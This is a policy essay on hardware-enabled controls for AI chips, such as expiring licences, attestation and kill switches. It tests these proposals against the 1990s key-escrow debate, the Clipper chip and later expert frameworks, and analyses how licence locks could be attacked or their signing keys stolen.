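# Designing AI Chip Governance to Avoid the Flaws of Key Escrow

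## Key escrow, its critics, and proposals to govern AI chips

AI chip governance means using features of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence to enforce rules about those chips, or to verify that their owners follow them. These features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are in the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. They either limit how the chip works or report on it. One proposal would make a chip stop working when its licence expired. Another would let its owner prove to an outsider which country the chip was in, or how large a computation it had done. Policy researchers and members of the US Congress have advanced most of these ideas as a way to keep advanced American chips out of China. Some also hope the same features could one day verify international rules on training the largest AI models.

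Opponents compare these mechanisms to key escrow, a policy that the US government promoted in the 1990s and then gave up. Under key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the decryption key. This is one form of exceptional access, a built-in way for a third party, usually a government, to read data that its owner has encrypted. When US and UK officials asked for exceptional access again in 2015, many of the security experts who had objected in the 1990s repeated and extended their objections. Much of what they wrote concerns engineering and institutions, so it may also apply to systems unrelated to wiretaps.

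### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a microcircuit for telephone encryption devices that would protect business and private calls while still letting police carry out lawful wiretaps. According to the US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had also considered doing nothing, which risked losing wiretaps to strong encryption, and backing weak encryption, which would have protected businesses and individuals poorly.

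Two Clipper telephones established a session key, a secret number used for one call, and each phone's chip used it to encrypt speech. The algorithm, Skipjack, was classified and used 80-bit keys, compared with 56 bits for DES, the government's existing standard cipher. The government stored a second key, the unit key, but not the session keys. The unit key was different in every chip, and the manufacturer programmed it in permanently. With each transmission the chip sent a "law enforcement access field", or LEAF, which contained the chip's serial number and the session key encrypted under the unit key. The chip encrypted the whole field under a family key that all Clipper chips shared.

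NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), from the government's standards institute, provided for two components of the unit key, each at least 80 bits long, and two escrow agents to hold them. NIST required independent generation of the components. An official who had both could rebuild the key by an operation called XOR, as the online Crypto Museum explains:

unit key = component 1 XOR component 2

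XOR compares two strings of bits position by position and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If the components are random and independent, one alone reveals nothing about the key, so a thief or a corrupt official would have needed both. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced that the agents were NIST itself, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Services Division.

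An official who found a Clipper call on a wiretap would open the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. The official would then present that number and the court authorisation to both agents, combine the components they released, recover the session key and decrypt both sides of the conversation. Because the unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip, anyone who obtained it could decrypt every call to or from that telephone, including calls recorded years before. The National Research Council described the result as strong protection against unauthorised parties and "no confidentiality at all" against authorised ones.

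The standard was voluntary and poorly received. Three industry organisations and 164 individuals told NIST that it had released too little information for full public comment, according to its notice in the Federal Register (1994). A larger group, including seven federal bodies, objected that NIST had proposed the standard without announcing the details of the escrow system. According to Crypto Museum, AT&T's TSD-3600 telephone encryptor was the only product that ever contained the Clipper chip. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996, including versions without Clipper, so buyers who disliked escrow had an easy alternative in the same product line. The government abandoned its push for key escrow in 2000 under pressure from industry, the European Union and others. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in October 2015.

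### The objections of 2015

By then the argument had started again. James Comey, the director of the FBI, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, warned that encryption was putting criminals' communications out of reach, and wanted providers to be able to hand over readable data on a lawful order. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, most of whom had already analysed key escrow in a 1997 paper, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They named three general problems and a further one, jurisdiction, which they thought might be the greatest.

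Exceptional access would undo forward secrecy, a good practice that the industry was then adopting. In the older arrangement, one long-term private key protects the session keys of all messages, so an attacker who records traffic for years and then steals that key can read all of it. With forward secrecy, the two parties negotiate a new key for each exchange, use their long-term keys only to prove who they are, and delete the session key afterwards. An attacker who breaks in can read messages sent between the break-in and its discovery, but older messages stay safe. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of recovering old session keys, which forward secrecy removes, and Abelson and colleagues concluded that all known methods of third-party escrow were incompatible with it. They saw a similar conflict with authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key hides a message and proves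 that nobody has altered it. A third party with a copy of that key could forge messages as well as read them.

Critics also worried about complexity. Every new feature can interact with existing ones and create a vulnerability, and an access mandate would have required hundreds of thousands of developers to build and test new features. Testing would also have been harder because police would use those features in secret. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, was indirect evidence of the risk. It came from one missing check on the length of a piece of data, stayed in the code for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. This shows how hard it is to write even ordinary encryption correctly, and escrow would have been harder still. A closer precedent was the export rules of the 1990s, which had led developers to support deliberately weakened ciphers. Some websites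 still accepted those ciphers in 2015, long after the policy had ended, and were vulnerable as a result.

Exceptional access would also create concentrated targets, meaning single keys, servers or organisations whose compromise affects every user of a system. Anyone who stole the police's keys could open everything the police could, and the holder of those keys might have a dishonest employee or poor security. Abelson and colleagues pointed to the then-recent breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which numerous federal agencies lost sensitive data because they had all relied on one insecure institution. Engineers would normally protect such a valuable key by keeping it offline or by splitting it among several people who have to act together. Clipper had split its keys, but the group thought both precautions were impractical because the police wanted data quickly. The objection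 therefore depends on the need for speed, and a key needed only a few times a year can be kept offline in a safe.

The group asked what would happen once more than one government demanded access. It asked whether a British developer whose messaging application had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access, and whether French and German organisations would use products that the US government could open when they could buy local ones that it could not. A global escrow system would need an agent that rival governments all trusted, or a separate set of keys for each government. The group advised legislators to reject any proposal that came without a concrete technical design and answers to a long list of questions.

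### Why governments want controls in AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or their descendants. To train a large model, a developer divides the work among thousands of chips connected by fast data links, known as the interconnect. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

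The United States has restricted exports of the most capable of these chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with GPUs worth more than $300 million to China on shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Two months later NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips into China, the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports. The scale of the smuggling is disputed. In October NVIDIA had called the known diversion insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing capacity, in a statement that Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays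 in Spanish. Some Chinese firms avoid the need to smuggle by renting computing power from foreign data centres, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters article in The Standard. Even a perfect record of every chip's location would therefore not show who was using it.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a further reason for putting controls in the chip. Export controls that work only at the border have to be broad to be effective, and broad controls cost American firms sales and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. A chip that could enforce the terms of its sale would allow narrower rules, aimed at particular users and uses. The report also considers the training of large models. An executive order of October 2023, then in force, required developers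 to report training runs above a threshold of computation, but the government had no technical means of checking the reports. Two countries that agreed to limit such runs would have the same difficulty checking compliance, and they would trust each other less than a government trusts its own developers.

These proposals build on a security arrangement that many modern chips already have. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a signing key, which is a secret number. The chip holds a matching public number that lets it check signatures but not produce them. When the chip powers on, a small piece of hardware and code called the root of trust checks the firmware's signature before letting it run, and the firmware then checks the software it loads. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust, so an error there undermines every later check. Theft of the signing key is as serious, because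 the chip cannot tell a thief's signature from the maker's. Signing keys for ordinary software have been stolen in this way. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2015 that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on keys that belonged to legitimate companies.

The CNAS proposal would add a hardened security module to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip operate only with valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The module would be fail-closed, meaning that the chip would stop working if the module could not complete a check, whereas a fail-open module would let it keep running.

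The same module would support remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant verifier a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. To stop a device from replaying an old statement, the verifier can first send it a nonce, a single-use number that the new statement must include. For facts about a computation, such as the length of a training run, CNAS relies on a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor. If it works as designed, the rest of the machine cannot read or alter its contents. A developer could use it to prove a claim about a training run without handing over the model or the data.

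### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA rejected built-in controls outright. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that any control that can disable a GPU remotely is a vulnerability, whoever holds it, and that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities. NVIDIA cited Clipper as the precedent, saying that researchers had found flaws that allowed tampering, that the escrow system had created central weak points, and that the mere existence of a government back door had undermined users' confidence. It said a kill switch would likewise be a single point of failure, in chips used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. NVIDIA compared it to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. The company did accept optional software features that the user controls, and it counted "find my phone" functions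 among them.

A year and a half earlier, CNAS had denied that on-chip governance needs secret monitoring or back doors. It pointed out that iPhones already refuse unauthorised applications and that Google remotely checks its data-centre chips for tampering. NVIDIA and CNAS were partly discussing different things, because NVIDIA objected to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas the buyer of a licensed chip would know about the licence from the start. But the buyer could not decline the licence, so the parking-brake comparison is fair on that point. NVIDIA's list of scanners and radars is a weaker argument against CNAS, which wanted these mechanisms mainly on specialised data-centre chips.

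CNAS and NVIDIA also worry about different attackers. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not generally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the chip, and it estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. That work would protect the mechanism from an owner who wants to defeat it. NVIDIA fears that a hacker or a hostile state will take over the mechanism and use it against the owner. Better tamper-proofing of the chip does little to prevent that, because the licence-signing key is kept elsewhere.

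On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that tracking would no longer be optional for some AI cloud providers outside the United States, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. They would have to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool cannot turn a chip off, and neither could the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require makers to track where advanced chips are. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before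 it connects, Infobae reports. That is close to the operating licence that CNAS described, and to what NVIDIA called a kill switch.

All these designs differ from Clipper in what the secret key does. Whoever held a Clipper unit key could decrypt the calls and listen to them. The holder of a licence-signing key can keep a chip running or let it stop, but learns nothing about the data on it. An attestation key lets a chip prove a fact to a verifier. A speed limit fixed at the factory needs no key. If this distinction holds, the objection about forward secrecy no longer applies, because nobody has to keep the means of decrypting anything. The other objections still apply, because they never depended on access to content. New code can contain errors whatever its purpose, a stolen or misused licensing key could affect every chip that obeys it, and the operator of a data centre in Malaysia may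 not want its chips to depend on a permit from the US government.

The distinction is weakest at the firmware. A chip ordinarily has to hold data in readable form while it computes, and firmware controls much of what the chip does. The CNAS design would force users to install the latest signed version, so that nobody could keep running firmware with a known flaw. But a party that can sign firmware and compel its installation could, in principle, also sign a version that copies the data out. The chip would then offer exceptional access after all, unless its hardware prevented the copying or the owner could inspect the new firmware and refuse it.

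## Tests for governance mechanisms drawn from the encryption debate

Between 1997 and 2019, four groups of experts set out how to judge proposals for exceptional access. Some wanted governments to drop the idea and others hoped to find a workable version, but they asked many of the same questions. Most of those questions also apply to a chip that checks a licence.

### The four frameworks

By 1997 the US government had moved on from Clipper to wider plans for "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) worked out what any system would need to meet the requirements that governments had in common, rather than judging any one product or bill. Governments wanted access to live communications as well as stored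 files, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request. They also wanted worldwide adoption. Whatever its design, such a system needs a path to the readable data that the user does not control, and a very sensitive secret key that somebody keeps safe for years and can still use quickly.

The group then assessed risk, complexity and cost. For each request, a recovery centre would have to verify the officer and the court order, identify the right user and data, check the dates, recover the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send such requests. By 2000 the system might have to cover most of an estimated 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys. A two-hour deadline would leave little time to investigate a doubtful request. Matt Blaze, one of the eleven, complained that key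 recovery would make an essentially free technology expensive, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997). By the group's own later account, its findings helped policymakers decide against a mandate.

When Abelson and colleagues returned to the subject in 2015, they had less detail to work with, because Comey and Cameron had said what they wanted but had not published detailed requirements. *Keys Under Doormats* therefore ended with about two dozen questions for legislators to settle before drafting a law. The questions about scope included which systems the law would cover, whether users could add their own encryption on top, and how to keep a tool for watching a few suspects from being used to watch everyone. The questions about design included what the programme would cost, which governments and foreign companies would take part, and whether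 outsiders could review the technical details. The group warned that review takes time. Researchers published the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to prove their identities to each other, in 1978, and nobody found its security flaw until 1995.

On deployment, the group asked who would certify products, who would be liable if the access mechanism leaked data, and what would happen "when (not if)" a critical secret got out. On evaluation, the last topic, it asked who would watch for abuse and under what conditions the law would end the programme (its sunset provisions). It suggested too little benefit, too much cost and too much abuse as possible grounds.

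The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, were more neutral. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, chaired the committee that wrote their report, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). The committee included academic cryptographers, executives from Microsoft and Intel, and a former research director of the National Security Agency (NSA). It accepted that exceptional access always weakens security to some degree and that its absence always hampers investigations to some degree, but did not think anyone could measure either effect precisely.

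The committee proposed eight questions. The first was whether an approach would give investigators access at the scale, speed and reliability they wanted. The others concerned its effects on security, civil liberties and commerce, its cost, its fit with existing law, its international consequences, and whether anyone could oversee it effectively. The committee developed and tested the questions using proposals from Ernie Brickell, formerly of Intel, Ray Ozzie, formerly of Microsoft, and Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego. None of the three was detailed enough for a technical evaluation, and the committee reached no verdict on them. Its notes on the security question are the most useful part for chips. They cover whether anyone can detect that a credential has been stolen, whether there is a reliable way to cancel it, and how much abuse is possible in the meantime.

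A year later, a working group convened by Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looked for a version of the problem small enough to discuss productively. Its members included a former general counsel of the FBI, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who had both co-written *Keys Under Doormats*. The group's paper, *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), set aside messages in transit, for which the group had found no promising approach. It concentrated on data stored on mobile phones, and on designs that keep the escrowed key inside the phone, where only someone who physically has the phone can get at it. A thief who defeated such a design could open only the phones in their possession, rather than every phone, as they could by breaking into a central store of keys.

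The group agreed on eight principles for judging such designs. Access should be useful to the police and should not worsen existing inequalities in law enforcement. A capability that opens one phone should be useless on any other, and should not noticeably weaken security for the general public. The police should need legal authorisation, under standards that limit the crimes and searches involved. Each use should leave a record that the phone's owner eventually sees, and there should be public reporting and oversight. The group added nine scenarios, such as a border officer who confiscates a phone and an insider at the manufacturer. For each, analysts should ask whether an attacker could compromise one phone, and how many in total. The group did not endorse any design, and its members disagreed about whether the law should require one. Schneier (2019), who had signed both the 1997 and 2015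 papers, wrote in *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands* that the main contribution seemed to be the principle that a back door into devices should not also open communications systems.

### Seven tests

Many of these questions concern police work and do not apply to chips. Those about the mechanism itself do, and they reduce to seven:

1. What secret must exist, and who holds it?
2. What does its theft or loss allow? This includes how many devices it affects, whether anyone would notice, and whether the holder could replace the secret.
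3. How quickly must it be usable?
4. How much complexity is added? Institutions and procedures count as well as code.
5. Can outsiders inspect the design?
6. Can authorised parties misuse the mechanism, or widen its purpose?
7. Whom must the user still trust, even if everything works as designed?

Secrets differ greatly in what a thief can do with them. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues compared a key-recovery agent with a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a public key. Someone who steals the authority's secret key can forge certificates, which is serious, but does not directly learn any customer's secrets, whereas someone who breaks into a recovery agent might learn all of them. The National Academies committee made a similar comparison between the key that a phone maker uses to sign software updates and a key that unlocks phones. A thief with the update key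 still has to write malicious software that works on the target, while a thief with an unlocking key can open any phone within reach.

The third test matters because speed affects how many people can use the key. A small, highly trained group uses the update key infrequently. Police might need an unlocking key several times a day, and the committee estimated that each manufacturer would receive thousands to tens of thousands of requests a year. More employees would then need authority to use the key, and any of them might be bribed or threatened.

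Two telephone scandals that Abelson and colleagues described in 2015 bear on the fifth and sixth tests. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including politicians, judges and journalists, apparently for money. In Greece, a 2003 software upgrade added wiretapping functions to a Vodafone switch. Vodafone had not bought these functions, so it lacked the auditing features that went with them. Somebody turned on the wiretapping without authority and tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. It was discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive. Careful staff screening might have prevented the Italian case, but to prevent the Greek one, Vodafone first needed to know what its own equipment could do.

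### Clipper under the seven tests

Clipper's secrets were each chip's unit key, which was split between NIST and the Treasury, and the family key that all the chips shared. The split was the design's best feature, because a thief who stole one agency's database could not use it without the other's.

A thief with both databases and the family key could have decrypted every Clipper call, and the victims could not have noticed. Because the unit keys were permanent, the only remedy would have been to replace every chip. The family key alone revealed only serial numbers, not speech. If the agencies had lost their components, the police would have lost their access, but the telephones would have kept working.

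The two-hour deadline came from later Commerce Department rules for recovery agents and did not apply to Clipper. An officer with a live wiretap would still have wanted the key components promptly, but would have needed them only once for each telephone. That made speed less important but misuse easier, because a unit key released under one court order would have kept working after the order expired unless somebody deleted it.

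Escrow supplemented an ordinary encrypting telephone with the LEAF, an extra programming step at the factory, two secure databases and a procedure for releasing their contents. The 1997 group thought the NSA, which designed the system, might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world, yet researchers found several failures in the system after 1993. According to the National Academies, the weaknesses in Clipper could have interfered with the government's access, but researchers found none that weakened the encryption between users. This limits NVIDIA's use of Clipper as a precedent, because the known flaws threatened the people who wanted to enforce escrow more than the people who owned the telephones. It does not affect NVIDIA's other complaint, about central weak points.

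Clipper did badly on the inspection test because the Skipjack cipher was classified, so nobody outside government could study it freely. It did little better on the misuse test. Both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, so an administration that wanted to abuse the system needed only its own officials to cooperate. Abelson and colleagues regarded the key owner's vigilance as the first line of defence against abuse, and secret access removes that defence. Even if everybody behaved properly, a Clipper customer had to trust the two escrow agencies, the police, the chip's manufacturer and a classified cipher, whereas the buyer of a similar telephone without escrow did not have to trust the agencies.

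### Where AI chips differ

In the encryption debate, the owner of a device was mostly the person to protect, whereas chip controls exist because a government suspects that some owners are its adversaries. The Carnegie group did consider a suspect who disables the access mechanism before her arrest, and asked whether enough suspects would do so to make it useless. The National Academies committee thought it impractical to design exceptional access that would work against a skilful adversary. It still saw a possible use for access to mass-market products, because most people, including some criminals, keep the default settings.

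Chip controls cannot rely on such habits. Anyone who has bought smuggled chips has a strong reason to remove a control, and so does a state that wants to train a large model in secret. Even a few such owners could defeat the purpose of the rules. The seven tests do not cover this problem because they assess only whether a mechanism is safe to have. A mechanism could pass all seven and fail to stop anybody, so reviewers also have to ask the committee's first question, whether the approach works, about every chip design.

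The difference also affects the main safeguard in the Carnegie proposal, which is to require physical possession of the phone. This protects phone owners because a hacker abroad does not have their phones. But the owner of an AI chip has it for years, in a private building, and can take it apart, so requiring physical access protects well against hackers but poorly against the owner. Old hardware is another gap. The National Academies committee expected people to keep using phones made before any access law, although the problem would fade as they upgraded. Similarly, chips sold before a control existed would keep working without it until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

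In 1997 Abelson and colleagues worried about the complexity of key recovery largely because a global system would connect thousands of agencies and millions of users. A licensing scheme for data-centre chips would be simpler, with a few manufacturers and a much smaller number of operators, whom the licensing office could get to know. The 1997 group noted that key recovery inside a single company is fairly safe because the administrator knows the staff and can question an odd request. Licence renewals also fall due on dates known in advance, so the office, unlike the police, could work with a key kept offline.

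Having few manufacturers also creates a risk. The National Academies committee warned that if a law required everyone to use the same technical approach, an exploitable flaw in it could be catastrophic. If one company makes most of the world's AI chips and gives them all the same security module, a single error in that module could disable the control on all of them or let an attacker shut down a large share of them.

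Stopping chips does a different kind of harm from reading messages. A licence-signing key resembles the certification authority's key in the 1997 comparison. If it were stolen, smugglers could use forged licences to run chips that should have stopped. This would harm the government, and lawful owners might not notice. If the licensing office lost the key, or an attacker blocked renewals, lawful owners would suffer instead, at least if their chips were fail-closed. Fail-open chips would keep running for everyone, so the control would lapse. Clipper's designers did not have to choose between fail-open and fail-closed, because a telephone could make calls without the escrow agents. The second test therefore needs separate answers for theft and for loss.

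If a data centre's chips stopped working, its operator would know at once, whereas the Greek wiretap ran undetected for ten months. The operator could also restore service with a valid licence, but an intercepted conversation cannot be made secret again. However, the damage from a shutdown begins immediately, and it could be severe if a hospital or a power company depended on the chips. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues likened exceptional access to a rule that every aircraft must be controllable from the ground. Such a rule might help in a hijacking, but they thought it so complex, costly and dangerous that nobody took it seriously. The comparison fits a licensed chip better than it fitted encryption, since it concerns control of a machine rather than access to information.

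The 2018 and 2019 frameworks also assumed access to American courts. The Carnegie group wrote from a US point of view, and its principles of authorisation and limitation rely on warrants and legal standards for issuing them. An export licence, however, is an administrative decision, often about a company in another country. If the US government refused to renew a foreign operator's licence, the operator might have no court to turn to. The sixth test is therefore harder to meet for chips than for American telephones, and a legal process that satisfies Americans may not reassure a foreign buyer.

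None of these differences fully applies to the key that signs a chip's firmware, because misuse of that key could expose content. The difficulty of writing malicious firmware protects chips less than it protects phones, because the likely thieves include intelligence services. The Carnegie Endowment group chose not to pursue secret updates as a way into phones, partly because people who suspected their updates might refuse them and miss security fixes. If a chip runs only the latest signed firmware, its owner cannot refuse an update and keep the chip working. The group also mentioned "transparency" tools, which let users confirm that they have received the standard update and not one altered for them by hackers or the police. Such a tool could warn a chip's owner about firmware made for one target, but it would not reveal a harmful function that the manufacturer had put in the standard version.

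## Offline licences that expire

An offline licence is a signed, limited permission that a chip can check without a live connection to the issuer. When the chip has used up the permission, it stops until its owner loads a new licence. The chip needs only the licence file, so the owner can download it, receive it by email or bring it in on a storage device.

These designs rely on expiry because an owner could easily block an "off" command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A chip that needs regular permission to keep running will stop sooner if it is isolated. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

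### How a licence works

In the 2025 design, the exchange has five steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, and the owner passes it to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private signing key.
3. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key and checks that the nonce is the one it generated.
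4. If both are correct, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the lock controls lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. A new nonce could match an old one by accident, but the chance would be about 1 in 10^25 even if a million chips used 36 trillion licences in five years, as Petrie estimates. His stated assumptions give only a tenth as many licences.

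The chip contains only the public key, which cannot sign anything, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. This stops owners from hoarding it, but an honest owner also needs a new licence after every power cut.

### Three versions of the lock

In January 2024, CNAS proposed its operating licence in outline, without a circuit design. The RAND Corporation, another think tank, published a similar idea the same month. CNAS compared its licence to the product keys that unlock commercial software and said that some hardware already used such licences. It wanted to start with firmware updates for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would be tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see whether anyone had interfered with them, and eventually tamper-proof. CNAS said the government would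 also need a record of who owned each chip, and some inspections, because otherwise a front company could keep renewing licences for chips it had already passed on.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number, and a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip. Counting cycles measures how long the chip runs, not what it computes, but that is enough for a lock that only turns the chip on or off.

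When the chip starts, the firmware checks its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the chip's identity matches, the serial number is higher than any already used, the allowance is reasonable and the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the serial number, so the licence cannot be reused, and begins counting down. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does no computation. The licences need no nonce, so a regulator can sign many in advance and the owner can store them.

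Petrie lists two hardware features as essential. The chip must reject both firmware that the manufacturer has not signed and older versions that lack the lock. It must also store its identity and the record of used licences in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite. He gives medium importance to attestation of the firmware version and licence use, several usage meters that check one another, and protection against tampering. NVIDIA's published description of its H100 implies that the chip has both essential features, but does not show how much of the secure memory is free.

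That free space could be a serious limit. Petrie suggests recording licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn once but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 60 spare eFuses that burns one per licence could use one licence a month for five years. But the chip loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off, so 60 restarts would exhaust the supply. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip produce a random request each time it starts, which is the nonce method of his later design.

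He estimated that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the lock within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. These estimates were rough because chip makers do not publish the internal details needed to confirm them. The faster option is also less secure. Whoever can sign firmware can remove the lock, so the manufacturer's key matters as much as the regulator's. And if a signed version contains a flaw, an owner who never installs the next version can keep exploiting it for at least as long as stored licences last.

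The 2025 design moves the lock out of the firmware and into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or routing data. If a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. The firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks, so replacing it does not unlock the chip.

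Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that makes 36,000, and Petrie gives a total of under 40,000 for the block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or about 0.5% of the chip

The silicon for the blocks would therefore cost little. Engineers would still have to fit the blocks into the chip's layout, which Petrie concedes could complicate the design, and they could not add them to a finished chip. An error in a block could also stop a lawful owner's chip from working.

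### The cost of unlocking one more chip

Security researcher Rohlf (2024) compared these mechanisms to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. He expected states to try far harder to break a chip lock than anyone tries to break an iPhone's. He therefore argued that a design is useful only if defeating the lock is very expensive and the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of chips.

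The total cost of unlocking N chips can be written as

total cost = F + c × N

where F is the cost of working out the attack and c is the cost of repeating it on each chip. If every chip has the same software flaw, c is almost nothing, and an attacker who has paid F once can unlock ten chips or ten thousand. If the attacker has to dismantle each chip and extract a different secret from it with special equipment, c is large. Petrie's firmware lock meets Rohlf's condition against physical attacks that need delicate work on each chip, but not against a bug in the firmware.

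Distributed blocks are meant to raise c. To bypass them physically, an attacker must alter or disrupt most of the thousands of separate circuits, which sit next to logic that the chip needs, and repeat the work on each chip. Even if an attempt on one block succeeded 99% of the time, and attempts were independent, the chance of defeating 1,000 blocks without a failure would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. In practice, an attacker could retry after some failures, but not after those that damaged the chip.

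The calculation does not apply to a design error, because every copy of a block would share it. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use other signature methods, including ones that should withstand a future quantum computer, and some would replace the random nonce with a counter. The simplest kind would use no cryptography. The issuer and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to reveal 50 that the block picked at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. Trying all 2^25 combinations at one guess a second would take about a year.

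Making attackers spend money on every chip is not sufficient if the cost per chip is low. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, and he aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Neither Petrie nor Rohlf estimates the cost of defeating the blocks, and nobody will know it until independent laboratories attack a real chip.

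Rohlf thought that a lock had to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar licences but requires only that, alongside ordinary export controls, they reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. This lower standard seems right for smuggling, where making each chip more expensive to use reduces the gain. It is less convincing for a secret training project, which might need only one successful attack on the lock. In both cases, Rohlf also warned, an adversary will buy chips without locks if equally powerful ones are available.

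### What a thief could do with the licence key

An attacker who steals the signing key can make valid licences for every chip that accepts the key, with almost no effort per chip. Even 10,000 security blocks on a perfect chip will approve these licences. Hardening the chip therefore makes the key a more attractive target. In this respect, Abelson and colleagues' objection to concentrated targets applies fully to licensing.

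A stolen licence key, unlike a stolen escrow key, gives no access to anyone's data. The thief also cannot use it to shut down other people's chips, because a licence can only add to an allowance. Petrie's firmware checks that the number in a licence is not negative, so a forged licence cannot reduce the allowance. The Taipei Times (2025) reported NVIDIA's warning that kill switches would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors. This is a strong argument against a remote command to disable chips, but a weaker one against an expiring licence, because an attacker who wants to stop chips has to destroy the issuer's keys, cut off the supply of licences for long enough or find a flaw in the lock.

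If an attacker destroyed the keys, every chip would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, but each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal.

Whether an issuer can recover from the theft of its private key depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new public key, but a thief who can make licences has no reason to install it, and lawful owners gain nothing from it. In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it, which protects it from tampering but also prevents the issuer from replacing it after a theft. Clipper's fixed unit keys had the same defect. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If an issuer divided a million chips into 20 equal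 batches, a thief with one stolen key could make licences for 50,000 of them. This works only if the issuer stores the private keys separately, and each new key requires a change to the chip's layout.

Some of the alternative blocks would also need something like an escrow database, because they share a secret with the issuer, who must keep a copy of the secret for each such block on every chip. A thief who copied the database could forge licences for those blocks, but still could not read data. The public-key blocks avoid this risk, which is a good reason to make them the main design.

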